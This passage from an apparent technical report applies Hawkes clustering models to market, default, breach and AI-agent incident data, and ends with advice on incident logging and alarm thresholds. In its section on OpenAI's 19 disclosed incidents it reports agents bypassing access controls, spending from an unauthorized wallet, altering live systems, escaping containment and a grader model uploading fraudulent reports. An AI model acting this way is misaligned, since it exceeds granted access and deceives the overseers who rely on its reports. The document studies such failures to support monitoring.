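- **Bundled timestamps.** When an exchange sent a second's worth of events in one batch and the analyst spread them over a single millisecond, independent events gave a branching ratio of about 0.86.

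The usual goodness-of-fit check did not detect the shifting rate. Filimonov and Sornette compared fitting a Hawkes process to "an excursion within a minefield".

The most direct remedy is to let the background rate vary. *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality* (Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette, 2019) used a statistical criterion to choose how much to let it vary, and strongly rejected a branching ratio of 1 for the markets studied. *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates* (Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette, 2021) found that a constant background rate added little bias in windows of up to two hours but as much as 0.3 in windows of several days.

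These studies make a strong case against the view that markets run permanently at n = 1, although Sornette is an author on all of them. Hardiman and Bouchaud supported that view with their quick formula, which does not require a choice of kernel. But the formula also assumes a constant background rate, so it does not answer the main objection. If the background rate is instead flexible enough to follow every burst, the fit will make the opposite error and attribute real triggering to outside causes.

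### Short periods of runaway growth

The branching ratio, n, can change over time. In *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, Sornette (2026) simulated systems in which n was usually 0.65 but rose to 1.35 for about eight times the average triggering delay. The average of n over the whole record was 0.79, but an ordinary fit with a constant n typically gave 0.96. An analyst relying on that fit would conclude that the system was always close to instability, although it was stable except for the brief period when it became unstable.

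Sornette's method looks for the start and end of a period of runaway triggering and compares that explanation with a temporary surge in the background rate. In simulations where such a surge was the true cause, the method wrongly reported runaway triggering less than 1% of the time.

A short record reveals how fast incidents are growing more reliably than it reveals n. With an exponential kernel, the growth rate is

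(n − 1) / average delay.

If an AI agent's incidents double every three and a half weeks, n could be 1.2 with an average delay of one week, or 1.4 with an average delay of two weeks. The operator can tell that n is above 1 but needs separate evidence about the delay to know by how much.

### One price change recorded as two

Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, found another source of false triggering in US share prices. A central feed combines data from more than a dozen exchanges, whose updates arrive at slightly different times. When a share price rises by a cent, the feed often shows two half-cent rises within a millisecond of each other. A Hawkes model fitted to this record treats the second rise as triggered by the first.

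Across eight heavily traded shares, about half of the recorded changes completed or reversed another change in this way. When Lee counted only prices that lasted at least a millisecond, the estimated amount of triggering within one second fell to about a third of its previous value.

Double counting has a predictable effect. If a monitoring system logs every incident twice in quick succession, half of the entries are duplicates, and the fitted branching ratio is roughly

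0.5 + n/2.

If every incident is recorded twice, the estimated share of incidents triggered by earlier ones would be about 0.5, even if no incident triggers another. This could happen with AI systems if one tool logs a forbidden file deletion and another logs the error message that follows.

Lee also found that the total branching ratio depended on how often the model allowed the background rate to change, but the amount of triggering within one second did not. An AI operator could similarly report how many incidents each incident triggers within a day or a week. That figure leaves out slower effects, but it is easier to estimate and compare between systems. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) advises treating a fitted branching ratio of exactly 1 on real data as a sign of a changing rate, the wrong kernel or a numerical problem, rather than a critical market.

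### Did one bankruptcy cause the next?

Corporate defaults come in waves, partly because recessions hurt many companies at once. A default can also harm other companies directly, for example when a bankrupt customer leaves its suppliers unpaid.

In an influential 2007 study, Sanjiv Das, Darrell Duffie, Nikunj Kapadia and Leandro Saita tested whether company finances and market conditions could explain why corporate defaults cluster. They used monthly data on more than 2,700 US companies from 1979 to 2004, of which about 500 defaulted. For each company, they estimated a changing default rate from its financial health, its share price, the stock market and interest rates. They then applied the time-rescaling check used for Hawkes models. The rescaled defaults would have formed a Poisson process if those factors explained all the clustering, but the defaults still clustered, so the model was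 missing something.

Duffie, Andreas Eckner, Guillaume Horel and Saita proposed in 2009 that the missing element was a hidden factor affecting all companies, which they called frailty. They found strong evidence for it and estimated that leaving it out could understate extreme losses on a loan portfolio by a factor of about ten. An AI counterpart would be an undiscovered flaw in a model that many products use.

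Others questioned whether the original test had found anything beyond a poor choice of factors. In 2010, David Lando and Mads Stenbo Nielsen repeated it on nearly the same defaults with different factors, and the unexplained clustering was no longer significant. They also showed that the test could miss contagion. If one default lowers another company's share price, and the model uses that price to predict the second default, the model already includes the effect of the first.

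Shahriar Azizpour, Kay Giesecke and Gustavo Schwenkler included all three explanations in a model published in 2018, using observed economic factors, a hidden factor, and a Hawkes term for contagion that raised the default rate after each default. They could separate contagion from the hidden factor because contagion raises the rate suddenly at each default and its effect then fades, while the hidden factor drifts whether or not anyone defaults. They found strong evidence of contagion even after allowing for the observed and hidden factors, and no significant clustering beyond what the three explained.

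Separating the hidden factor from contagion depends on assumptions about how that factor behaves. The two are much harder to tell apart if the factor can jump, as an AI system's failure rate can after a faulty update. The share of defaults attributed to contagion also depends on which common factors the model includes. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026), which applies the quick formula to bankruptcy counts, similarly warns that the economic cycle can distort the branching ratio.

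To repeat the default studies for AI, researchers would need regular records of each deployment's model version, permissions and usage, including deployments with no incidents. The default studies relied heavily on data from companies that survived, which showed how often the same conditions did not lead to default.

### What clustering does to a bank's capital

Banks hold capital against operational losses such as fraud, IT failures and legal penalties. Under the Basel II rules, a bank could use its own model to estimate the yearly loss it would expect to exceed only once in 1,000 years. Banks commonly drew the number of losses from a Poisson distribution, drew a size for each and added them up. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, agreed in 2017 to replace these models with a standard formula, partly because banks' results were hard to compare.

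Whether clustering changes the capital estimate depends on the sizes of the losses. For losses with very heavy tails, one enormous loss usually causes the worst year, so

P(yearly total > x) ≈ average number of losses × P(one loss > x).

Only the average number of losses appears in this formula, so clustering has little effect.

The table applies this to the coding agent, which has 12 incidents a year that cost $5,000 each on average. The clustered version is a Hawkes process with a branching ratio of 0.75, and each cluster falls within one year. The heavy-tailed costs follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a cost exceeds x dollars is (1,667/x)^1.5.

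| Yearly cost exceeded once in 1,000 years | Independent incidents | Clustered incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Every incident costs $5,000 | $120,000 | about $560,000 |
| Heavy-tailed costs, averaging $5,000 | about $930,000 | about $1.03 million |

If every incident costs the same, clustering raises the required reserve more than fourfold. If costs are heavy-tailed, clustering adds only about a tenth, and the operator would do better to study how expensive one incident could become. The calculation assumes that an incident's cost does not depend on the rest of its cluster, so clustering matters more if expensive incidents trigger more incidents and costlier ones.

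### Data breaches and IT outages

Yannick Bessy-Roland, Alexandre Boumezoued and Caroline Hillairet published a Hawkes model of US data breaches in 2021, using a public database from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer organisation. They grouped breaches by type and by the kind of organisation affected, and let breaches in each group raise the rate of breaches in the others. The model fitted better with a kernel that rose before it fell than with the usual exponential one. They used it to forecast the full range of possible breach counts, which insurers need to set reserves.

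The delayed peak might reflect the time attackers need to reuse a method, but it could also come from reporting. The database is organised by when a breach became public, which can be months after it happened. If news of one breach leads other companies to check their systems, their older breaches will appear in the record soon afterwards.

*Hawkes Processes in Large-Scale Service Systems* (Göbbels, 2023) applied the method to monitoring data from ING, a Dutch bank. The data combined unplanned outages with automatic alerts about the state of the bank's systems. Göbbels grouped messages with similar wording, then labelled each one by its group, its place in the bank's IT systems and whether it was an alert or an outage. The fitted model estimated how much each kind of message raised the rate of every other kind.

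Those estimates show which messages help predict others, not which ones cause them. If a failed server sets off one alert immediately and another a minute later, the first will appear to trigger the second. Engineers can still use the pattern to find previously unknown connections between systems.

### What AI incident records have and lack

The California tests used 597 earthquakes above their threshold, and the market studies used millions of price changes. Public AI records are much smaller. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October 2026, and the study of California's self-driving cars covered 75 incidents in 128 months. Companies could get far more data by including automatic alerts, as ING did, but they seldom publish such records. Göbbels removed incident details from the public version of the ING study.

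AI systems can log events to the millisecond inside a company, but public reports may give only the date when someone discovered or disclosed the problem. For some of OpenAI's June incidents, that date was months after the incident. Earthquake records also have a known detection threshold. Mizrahi and colleagues estimated that their record was complete above magnitude 3.6, and discarded smaller earthquakes. AI incidents have no common severity scale on which to set such a cut-off.

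Seismologists can also rely on the Omori law of aftershock decay, which Laub and colleagues describe as 130 years old, and on forces in the Earth's crust that change little over decades. No comparable law describes how quickly an AI failure's influence fades, and a new model, memory system or set of permissions could change that rate overnight.

But AI operators can run experiments that seismologists cannot. If a company saves an agent's state just before an error, it can restart the agent many times, with the error and without it, and compare what follows. If the error leads to d extra incidents on average, counting indirect ones, and each incident triggers the same number of others on average, then

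n = d / (1 + d).

Three extra incidents would give a branching ratio of 0.75. Both sets of runs use the same agent model, task and tools, so a shared cause cannot explain the difference. The comparison measures only triggering within the restarted runs, and misses failures that spread through people, other companies' systems or later training.

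## Fitting clustering models to AI incident records

Researchers have only begun to fit these models to AI failures. The most direct test so far, *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026), checked whether an agent's earlier errors help predict its later ones. They did in both datasets, but the improvement in prediction rests on few errors and does not show that one error caused the next.

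### Predicting an agent's next error

Yan and colleagues used 163 sessions from AgentLogs, which records coding agents working on GitHub. The sessions came from five software projects and contained 161 errors of two types. An action error is an invalid step, and a state error is a false statement about the project or its environment. In one session, an agent tried to read a script at the wrong path, although an earlier search had shown the correct one. Three minutes later it reported that a setup step was missing, but the code it had inspected contained that step.

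The baseline model was a Poisson process whose rate depended on the project, the type of error, the AI model behind the agent and how long the session had run. The second model also let each error affect the rate of later errors, as in a Hawkes process, with the effect fading within minutes. Both were fitted to 85 sessions from earlier tasks, then scored on 78 sessions from later tasks, which contained 52 errors.

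The other dataset was ODCV-Bench, in which agents carry out multi-step tasks with conflicting goals and constraints. It had 9,017 scored decisions from 950 runs by 12 AI models. In 270 of these decisions, the agent made a technical mistake, such as leaving out a required argument or calling a tool that did not exist. The runs had no timestamps, so the memory faded with each decision instead of each minute.

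The score is the natural logarithm of the probability a model assigned to the record, including the stretches without errors. It is measured in nats, and a gain of 1 nat means the assigned probability was about 2.7 times as high.

| Dataset | Prediction | Gain from history (nats) | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLogs | When errors occur | 10.0 | 3.0 to 17.6 | 1.9 to 19.3 |
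| AgentLogs | When they occur and of which type | 15.3 | 6.1 to 25.2 | 4.6 to 27.7 |
| ODCV-Bench | Whether a decision fails, per 1,000 decisions | 4.2 | 1.9 to 7.0 | 1.6 to 7.7 |

The timing gain of 10 nats over the 52 errors in AgentLogs means that the model assigns each error about 21% more probability on average. The same calculation for ODCV-Bench gives about 15% per failure. History therefore improves the forecasts, but not enough to predict when the next error will come.

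The AgentLogs result depends on very few sessions. Of the 78 test sessions, 49 had no errors, 21 had one and only 8 had more. The memory could raise the forecast only for the 23 errors that followed an earlier one in the same session. An earlier version of the test used 26 sessions with 20 errors, and its 95% intervals included zero for both predictions. Yan and colleagues moved to the larger test set after exploring different models, and their intervals do not account for that exploration. History improved the predictions in four of the five projects. In the fifth, the training sessions contained no action errors.

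The choice of sessions and labels adds further uncertainty. Yan and colleagues discarded any session in which they could not determine whether every action and claim was correct, keeping only 86 of the 209 newly reviewed sessions. If sessions with many errors were the hardest to reconstruct, the sample understates clustering. They also call their error labels provisional. They dated each error to when it occurred, but some errors became recognisable only later, so a supervisor watching live would have had less history to use.

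### Difficult tasks or errors that cause errors

An earlier error can help predict later ones without causing them, because it may be a sign that the task is hard. If the 52 test errors had fallen at random across the 78 sessions, about 11 sessions would have had more than one error, with an average of 2.2 each. Only 8 sessions had more than one, but they averaged 3.9 each. This clustering could have arisen because the agents in those sessions built on their own mistakes or because they had the 8 hardest tasks.

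ODCV-Bench shows the same pattern. Its 270 failures fell in 159 runs, compared with about 235 if they had been spread at random. The baseline already allowed for differences between AI models and between scenarios, but that removes only part of the difficulty because, for example, one model may struggle with one particular scenario. Yan and colleagues list hidden task difficulty, missing records and changes in the agent's activity as possible sources of clustering, and warn against reading the ODCV-Bench coefficients as branching ratios.

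Controlled experiments give better evidence of triggering. Yan and colleagues cite one in which researchers inserted wrong earlier steps into a model's context. Accuracy on later steps fell in models of different sizes, but not in the tested versions that reason before they answer. If that holds for agents, switching to a reasoning model should lower the branching ratio, and the operator would need a new estimate. Restarting saved coding-agent sessions with and without a particular error would directly test whether that error triggers others, but Yan and colleagues ran no new agents.

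### Errors that pass between stages of a self-driving car

A self-driving car's perception software works in stages, and Pan and colleagues model how errors pass from one stage to the next. The error rate at a later stage is a constant plus a contribution from every error at the stage before it:

λ(t) = λ₀ + α·exp(−β(t − t₁)) + α·exp(−β(t − t₂)) + …

- λ₀ is the rate of errors that the later stage makes on its own.
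- t₁, t₂ and so on are the times of errors at the earlier stage.
- α is the immediate rise in the rate after each of those errors.
- β is the speed at which that rise fades.

Each earlier error adds α/β later errors on average. Unlike in a basic Hawkes process, an error never triggers more errors at its own stage, so a cluster has to end when it reaches the last stage.

This model needs data on how errors move between components, which public datasets don't provide. California's reports on self-driving tests cover whole cars, and other datasets cover single components. Pan and colleagues therefore simulated a car that detects objects in camera images and in laser scans, then combines the two to locate each object. They made the detectors fail at rates based on published tests in bad weather. In fog, for example, each detector had a 60% chance of an injected error.

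They simulated seven driving scenarios, with 30 drives of 200 seconds in each. They fitted their model to the first 180 seconds of each drive and predicted the number of location errors in the last 20. The model's predictions had the lowest average error in all seven scenarios, but its advantage was clear only when bad weather came and went. When bad weather lasted for the whole drive, the standard reliability models did about as well because the error rate hardly changed.

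This result shows that errors at one stage help to forecast errors at the next, at least in a simulation built to pass them on. It does not show that a triggering model forecasts better than one that accounts for the weather, because the competing models had either a constant rate or a smooth trend and could not capture a sudden rise in errors caused by fog. A fairer comparison would include a model whose error rate changes with the conditions.

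Pan and colleagues also tested their method on artificial data in which each error triggered an average of 0.3 later ones, with an average delay of 3.3 time units. When they analysed the full record, they recovered the 0.3 almost exactly. To save computing time, they also tried cutting the record into pieces and ignoring any links between them. Pieces of 50 units gave nearly the same estimate, but with pieces of 10 units the estimate fell to 0.25 and the apparent background rate rose. An operator who analyses each day's log separately will miss links in the same way if errors take a day or more to have an effect.

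### What public databases count as one incident

Public databases hold thousands of AI incidents, but their editors combine related events into single entries. The AI Incident Database counts a harmful event or continuing episode as one incident and adds later lawsuits and investigations to the same entry. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor groups news reports that cover the same story. For example, OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) is a single entry covering multiple escapes by OpenAI's agents and breaches at several companies. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) covers deletions that multiple developers reported.

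Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, pooled these two databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository, and arrived at 9,001 incidents since 2016. They then compared 1,901 of them with what the companies involved had told investors. To remove duplicates, they looked for records with similar wording dated within 45 days of each other and used a language model to decide which ones described the same incident. They instructed it to merge records of the same event, of one continuous episode involving the same system and company, or of a response to either. It was not to merge records of separate events of the same kind or of similar harms by different companies. They also told it to keep records apart when unsure, because a wrong merge erases an incident and a missed one only leaves a duplicate.

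These rules suit a study of corporate disclosure, but they remove much of the clustering that a Hawkes model is meant to measure. If a database treats each cluster as one episode, the coding agent with 12 incidents a year in three clusters will have about three entries a year, which arrive like a Poisson process. An analyst would then estimate an extremal index of 1 and a branching ratio of zero. Seismologists similarly decluster earthquake records, but they keep the original list.

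The rules also remove some kinds of clustering more than others. If one company's agent repeats a mistake for a week, the record has one entry, whereas the same failure at five companies produces five. A model fitted to the pooled record could therefore overestimate the share of clustering that occurs between companies and miss most of the clustering within them.

Using the underlying news reports instead creates the opposite problem. When Abraham and colleagues counted self-driving incidents by month of occurrence, the variance was only 1.2 times the mean, so the quick formula gives a branching ratio of about 0.09. The higher variance discussed earlier gives a ratio above 0.7. We can't learn much about the cars from either ratio, because the higher one probably reflects repeated news coverage and editors had already merged the incidents behind the lower one.

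A database could avoid both problems by keeping each episode as one entry and recording the number and dates of the separate events in it. Even a rough range for the number, like the one for the chatbot conversations about self-harm, would show about how many more events than entries there are.

Some lists cannot be used to estimate a rate because of how the cases were chosen. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, for example, describes 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen came from the researchers' own tests, where they found more than 100 cheating solutions and picked the ones that looked most interesting. Another 21 came from reports that Anthropic publishes about its models. The list is useful for learning what agents do, but the number of cases per month depends on who published a report and which cases the researchers found interesting.

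### Late reports and missing dates

Fitting a Hawkes model requires the dates when incidents occurred, but public records often give only the date when someone wrote about them. Allmendinger and colleagues found a starting date for 4,276 of their 9,001 incidents. Where they had both dates, the database's date was a median of 117 days after the starting date, and for a quarter of the incidents the gap was at least 485 days.

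Delays like these can hide clusters or create false ones. Abraham and colleagues fitted a curve to the delays in reports about self-driving cars and estimated that half of reports appear within about 17 days of the incident, but a quarter take more than three months. If four incidents happened in one week and journalists learned of each one separately, the reports could easily be spread over about three months. If one investigation uncovered all four, they would be reported on the same day, along with any older incidents it found.

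Rounding dates also creates clusters. When Allmendinger and colleagues knew only the month or year in which harm began, they used its first day. This is harmless for matching incidents to annual filings, but it puts unrelated incidents together on January 1 and, as they note, raises the counts for the first quarter of each year. If a Hawkes model were fitted to those dates, many incidents would appear to trigger others instantly.

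Abraham and colleagues correct for late reports with nowcasting, a method that public-health agencies use when some recent disease cases have not yet been reported. The analyst estimates what share of reports usually arrives within a given time and divides the current count by that share. According to their curve, about 59% of reports arrive within 30 days, so if a database now holds 6 reports about incidents from 30 days ago, the eventual number will probably be about 10. They applied the correction to the latest six months of self-driving car data.

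Nowcasting helps correct the recent trend for reporting delays, but it can't restore clusters, because it scales up the incidents already reported without showing when the missing ones happened. If nobody has yet reported a burst of failures from last month, the corrected count for that month is still zero. The method also assumes that delays follow a stable pattern, and a single company can disrupt that pattern by publishing a backlog.

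### More use and more attention

Growing use of AI also raises incident counts. Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents to company filings, with 790 from the seven years before 2023 and 1,111 from 2023 to early September 2026. The average rose from about 9 a month to about 25 after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

As with the market data, assuming a constant background rate would make this growth look like triggering. Even if all the incidents were independent, the dispersion index for the whole record would be about 4.8, and the quick formula would give a branching ratio of 0.54 instead of zero. The error would be greater with a larger rise, reaching 0.83 if reports averaged 12 a month in one period and 96 a month in the next, equally long period.

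The remedy is to model incidents per unit of use. Abraham and colleagues could do this for self-driving cars in California, which had 39 incidents in 23.4 million miles, or about 1.7 per million. For deepfakes, they had to use a proxy: the number of users who had starred eight popular deepfake tools on GitHub, with older stars given less weight. They also used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for public attention. With these adjustments, the jump in risk came in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. But GitHub stars measure interest in a tool rather than how many fake videos people make with it, so the adjusted figures are a much weaker guide to risk than incidents per mile.

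Media attention can rise while harm falls. When the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its collisions fell almost to zero in California's official records. In the AI Incident Database, risk appeared higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, because journalists were paying more attention, though the difference could be due to chance. In a Hawkes model fitted to news-based data, that extra attention could easily show up as triggering.

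Abraham and colleagues used California's collision reports, which companies must file within ten days, to check how reliable the news-based record is. The AI Incident Database had no more than 4 self-driving incidents in any month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12. They also sorted each month into one of six phases, from no known incidents through rapid expansion to rare and under control. The phases from the two records matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

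They concluded that a statistical model alone cannot determine the phase, and that experts who know where companies are using the technology should decide with the model's help. They also considered a Hawkes process but did not use it because the data were too sparse to fit it reliably.

### The 19 incidents that OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's public list of 19 incidents involving misbehaving agents shows how much an analysis can depend on how someone counts incidents. Forlini reports that the incidents occurred from January to October 6, 2026, mostly in May or June.

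Four of the cases show why they are hard to group. In June, an internal model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. On June 26, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Also in June, an agent looking up public data gained access to live internal systems and changed them. On October 6, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

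These four incidents might form only two groups if we sort them by cause. Live internet access during training and tests, which OpenAI has since blocked, probably contributed to all three June cases, while the grader's false reports look like a separate problem. Grouping by model or training run depends on how the models are related. The hospital and wallet cases belong together if the internal model and the GPT-5.6 Sol model came from the same training run, but not otherwise.

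Grouping strictly by model can also split one incident into several. For example, OpenAI says several models took part in the Hugging Face break-in, although one research model was behind most of it.

To see how grouping affects the statistics, suppose the 19 incidents came from 4 models, 7 training runs and 5 causes. These three numbers are invented.

| Unit of grouping | Groups | Average size | Extremal index |
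|---|---|---|---|
| Single incident | 19 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Training run | 7 | 2.7 | 0.37 |
| Cause | 5 | 3.8 | 0.26 |
| Model | 4 | 4.8 | 0.21 |

The extremal index changes almost fivefold even though no agent's behavior has changed. Treating all incidents from one model as a cluster is also a mistake, because a model that millions of people use will have many unrelated failures.

Counting smaller events would raise the total. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents made on a little-used German wiki for software developers. OpenAI refers to them collectively as "the wiki incident". If each post counted as an incident, the posts would outnumber the 19 listed cases by about 900 to one. In a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI acknowledged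 that AI developers "do not yet have a clear standard" for reporting this kind of behaviour.

### Why 19 incidents cannot reveal the cause

The concentration in May and June is probably not a coincidence. Those two months make up 61 of the 279 days from the start of January to October 6, so a constant rate would put about 4 of the 19 incidents in them. Instead, most of the incidents, meaning at least 10, fell in those months. The chance of such a concentration under a constant rate is about 3% or less, even after allowing for choosing the busiest pair of months afterwards.

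But the dates fit all the explanations suggested earlier: more agents at work, closer searches of the logs, a shared flaw, or triggering. A fourfold rise in either the number of agents or the thoroughness of the searches would be enough to explain them.

The fall after June may also be partly due to late discovery. OpenAI found the June 26 wallet payment only in September. If that delay is typical, many incidents from August and September would still have been undiscovered in mid-October. But OpenAI tightened its security and extended its monitoring in response to the earlier incidents, which may have caused a real decline. An analyst would need the discovery date of each incident and the dates of those changes to tell how much of the fall is real.

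More careful statistics will not distinguish outside shocks from triggering with so few incidents. The tests by Baars and colleagues could hardly do so even with about 5,000 events, and OpenAI's list is less than half a percent of that size.

Direct evidence about individual incidents would help more than a longer list of dates. In the Hugging Face episode, for example, investigators could see that agents used credentials another agent had posted. One such link is better evidence of triggering than the timing of the 19 cases.

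### What to record

An operator who wants to fit these models later has to collect the right information at the time. Six fields matter most:

- **Time of occurrence.** It should be as exact as the system allows, with a note of how exact it is. An incident known only to have happened in June should carry that range, not the date June 1.
- **Time of discovery.** The gap between the two times shows how many recent incidents are probably still missing. It also shows whether a burst in the log comes from the agents or from a search of old records.
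- **Model version.** This should include the training run, the prompt, the tools and the permissions, because a change to any of them can change the rate.
- **Cause.** Incidents that share a fault should share a label, such as the name of a faulty update. Investigators often learn the cause late, so they need to be able to correct it.
- **Parent incident.** This is the earlier incident that led directly to this one, with the evidence for the link, such as a false note that the agent read. "None" and "unknown" should be separate answers.
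- **Exposure.** The operator should record the amount of use by model version and by day or hour, including all the sessions in which nothing went wrong, and the share of those sessions that someone checked.

The cause and parent fields do different jobs, as a short invented log shows:

| Incident | Occurred | Found | Cause | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | June 3 | June 3 | Faulty update | None |
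| B | June 3 | June 5 | Faulty update | None |
| C | June 4 | June 5 | False note from A | A |
| D | June 6 | June 6 | False note from C | C |
| E | June 20 | August 1 | Expired password | None |

Only two of the five incidents, C and D, have a recorded parent, so the branching ratio is 2/5, or 0.4. From the dates alone, A to D look like one cluster in which A led to the other three, which would give a ratio of 3/5, or 0.6. But B happened when it did because of the update, and cleaning up after A would not have prevented it.

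Exposure records need the same care as incident records. Yan and colleagues did not count a stretch of a session as error-free if they could not tell what had happened in it, and operators should do the same. If a company checks 10% of its sessions in May and 40% in June, it will find about four times as many incidents even if the AI's behaviour has not changed. An analyst can correct for this if the company records what share of sessions it checked.

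Even if the log correctly records which incident triggered which, estimating a true branching ratio of 0.75 to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes nearly 300 incidents, or 24 years at 12 incidents a year. Operators can collect enough data sooner by also logging minor errors and blocked actions, as the AgentLogs study did with invalid steps and false statements. But minor errors may trigger one another more or less often than serious ones do, so operators should also record severity and check whether the estimate changes as they leave out minor errors.

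## Setting monitoring thresholds when failures cluster

An operator with a good incident log still has to decide which counts call for action. The simplest rule is a fixed limit, such as an alarm whenever a month has four or more incidents. Suppose the coding agent averages one incident a month. If incidents are independent, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, and the share of months with an alarm is

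1 − exp(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) ≈ 1.9%.

That is about one alarm every four and a half years. Now suppose the incidents come in 3 clusters a year, each falling within one month, with geometrically distributed sizes averaging 4. The agent still averages one incident a month, but the alarm goes off in about 10% of months, or more than once a year.

The extra alarms are false if they are meant to show that the agent has become less safe, because the long-run failure rate has not changed. If they are meant to catch a chain of failures in progress, most of the extra alarms are correct but come late.

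An alarm is also poor evidence of a real change when incidents cluster. Doubling the rate of independent incidents raises the share of months with an alarm more than sevenfold, from 1.9% to 14%. If clusters come twice as often, that share only doubles, from 10% to 21%.

Raising the limit reduces false alarms but delays the response to real chains of incidents. When incidents cluster, the operator would need a limit of 11 incidents to bring alarms back to about 1.9% of months.

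| Alarm limit (incidents in a month) | Months with an alarm, usual rate | Months with an alarm, clusters twice as often | Incidents that come after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 21% | 32% |
| 8 | 3.8% | 8.5% | 10% |
| 11 | 1.8% | 4.4% | 4% |

The last column shows the largest share of incidents the operator could prevent by ending a cluster as soon as the alarm goes off, assuming each cluster is the only one in its month. With a limit of 11, that share is only 4%, and the operator would take almost two years on average to notice that clusters had become twice as common.

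### Counting clusters instead of incidents

Alternatively, the operator can count clusters, which requires only the incident dates and a gap that separates one cluster from the next, such as the seven days used earlier in the runs estimator.

At 3 clusters a year, an alarm for three or more new clusters in a quarter goes off by chance in 4% of quarters, or about once in six years. If the rate doubles, it goes off in 19% of quarters, so the operator notices after about 16 months on average. This alarm gives fewer false alarms and detects the change sooner than the limit of 11 incidents a month, which gives a false alarm about every four and a half years and takes about 23 months to detect the change.

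Counting clusters misses changes in their size. If the average cluster grew from 4 incidents to 8, the incident rate would double but the number of clusters would stay the same. The method can also fail when incidents become so frequent that no week passes without one, because the log then shows a single cluster that never ends and the alarm doesn't go off. The operator therefore needs a second threshold, based on how many incidents a cluster contains or how long it lasts.

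### Widening the limit, as disease surveillance does

Public health agencies also monitor counts that cluster, because people infect one another and because one batch of contaminated food can make many people ill. One widely used method, which Farrington and colleagues published in 1996, sets a wider limit for diseases whose counts vary more. Zareie, Poorolajal and colleagues (2023), in *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model*, describe how it works:

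1. Fit a trend to past weekly counts to get the expected count for the current week, μ.
2. Estimate the dispersion index of the counts, φ (phi).
3. Give less weight to past weeks with unusually high counts, which may have been outbreaks, and fit the trend again.
4. Raise an alarm if the current count is above U.

The upper limit is

U = μ × [1 + (2/3) × z × √(τ/μ)]^(3/2).

Here z sets the rate of false alarms and is 1.645 for a target of 5%. τ (tau) is φ plus an allowance for the uncertainty in μ. The powers correct for the lopsided distribution of small counts. (Zareie and colleagues print the outer power as 2/3, which appears to be a misprint, since their lower limit has 3/2.)

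For the coding agent, μ is 1 a month. If φ is 1 and μ is known exactly, U is 3.0, which gives the original alarm threshold of four incidents. With the agent's dispersion index of 7, U rises to 7.7, so the alarm goes off at eight. That happens in 3.8% of months, close to the 5% target. If the operator has only a year of data, the allowance for uncertainty raises U to 8.1 and the alarm threshold to nine.

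The method needs a long and fairly stable record. The original version uses only a few weeks from each past year, while a 2013 revision by Noufaily and colleagues uses more of the recent data and adjusts for the season. Zareie and colleagues warn that forecasts can be inaccurate for new diseases with little data, and an operator has the same problem with a newly released AI model.

Step 3 can also undo the wider limit. If the operator gives past clusters little weight, φ falls towards 1 and the alarm threshold drops back towards four incidents. This makes sense for an operator who wants to catch each chain, but one checking whether the long-run rate has changed should keep past clusters in the baseline.

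This approach has had mixed results in public health. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* tested three algorithms on 959 diseases. Two algorithms that allow for extra variation had similar false-alarm rates, and the third had a rate about twice as high. One of the two is based on the quasi-Poisson model, which Farrington's method also uses. Diseases with the lowest counts had the lowest false-alarm rates, but there were so many of these diseases that they produced the most false alarms. In *Lean back and wait for the alarm?*, a test of six algorithms on hospital infections, the Farrington method detected all seven sporadic outbreaks. But on the endemic infection data, it accounted for six of the nine cases with too many false alarms.

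An operator with many AI deployments would also get most of its false alarms from quiet ones. If 100 independent deployments each have a 1.9% chance of a false alarm in a given month, there is an 85% chance of at least one. *A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings* (Duchemin, Noufaily and Hocine, 2023) extends the revised Farrington method to many sites at once. The extended method is designed to show where an unusual rise is happening as well as when, and the paper applies it to sick leave across companies. An AI operator could use the same method by treating each customer or deployment as a site.

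None of these methods works well on public AI records. In the self-driving data that Abraham and colleagues studied, 57% of months had no incident, and reports came an average of 170 days late. A monthly alarm based on those reports would typically go off more than five months after the incidents. Abraham and colleagues recommend that experts use such statistics to help judge the state of a risk, rather than rely on automatic triggers.

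### A cumulative-sum test against a Hawkes baseline

A cumulative-sum test keeps a running score that rises when incidents are more frequent than expected and falls in quiet periods. If the expected rate comes from a Hawkes model, the test can allow for ordinary clustering. To look for a change in the background rate, the operator would:

1. Fit a Hawkes model to a period of normal operation.
2. Choose the smallest change worth detecting, such as a doubling of the background rate from 3 a year to 6.
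3. At each incident, add the logarithm of the intensity with the change divided by the intensity without it.
4. Between incidents, subtract the difference between the two intensities multiplied by the time that has passed. Here that is 3 a year, or about 0.06 a week.
5. Reset the score to zero whenever it falls below zero, and raise an alarm when it passes a chosen limit.

An incident after a long quiet period adds ln(6/3), or 0.69. If another follows a week later, the intensity is by then about 17 a year without the change and 20 with it, so the second incident adds only 0.16. A chain of four incidents a week apart adds about 1.1 in total, compared with 2.8 for four isolated incidents. The test therefore gives little weight to incidents that were already likely under the baseline.

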